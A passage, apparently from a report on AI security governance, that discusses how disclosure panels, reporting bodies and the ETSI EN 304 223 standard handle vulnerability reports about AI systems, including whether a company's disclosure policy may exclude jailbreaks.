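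CFD's panel could rule against a vendor only if the vendor had agreed to take part. FLARE-AI's reports are not in the form that regulators such as the EU's AI Office require, though some recipients can forward them to the authorities. Standards may eventually add pressure. HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard* reports that a European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, requires organisations that develop or operate AI systems to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. HackerOne sells services for running such policies, so it has an interest in the standard's success, but it concedes that the standard is not itself a legal requirement. A company could also comply by publishing a policy that excludes jailbreaks.
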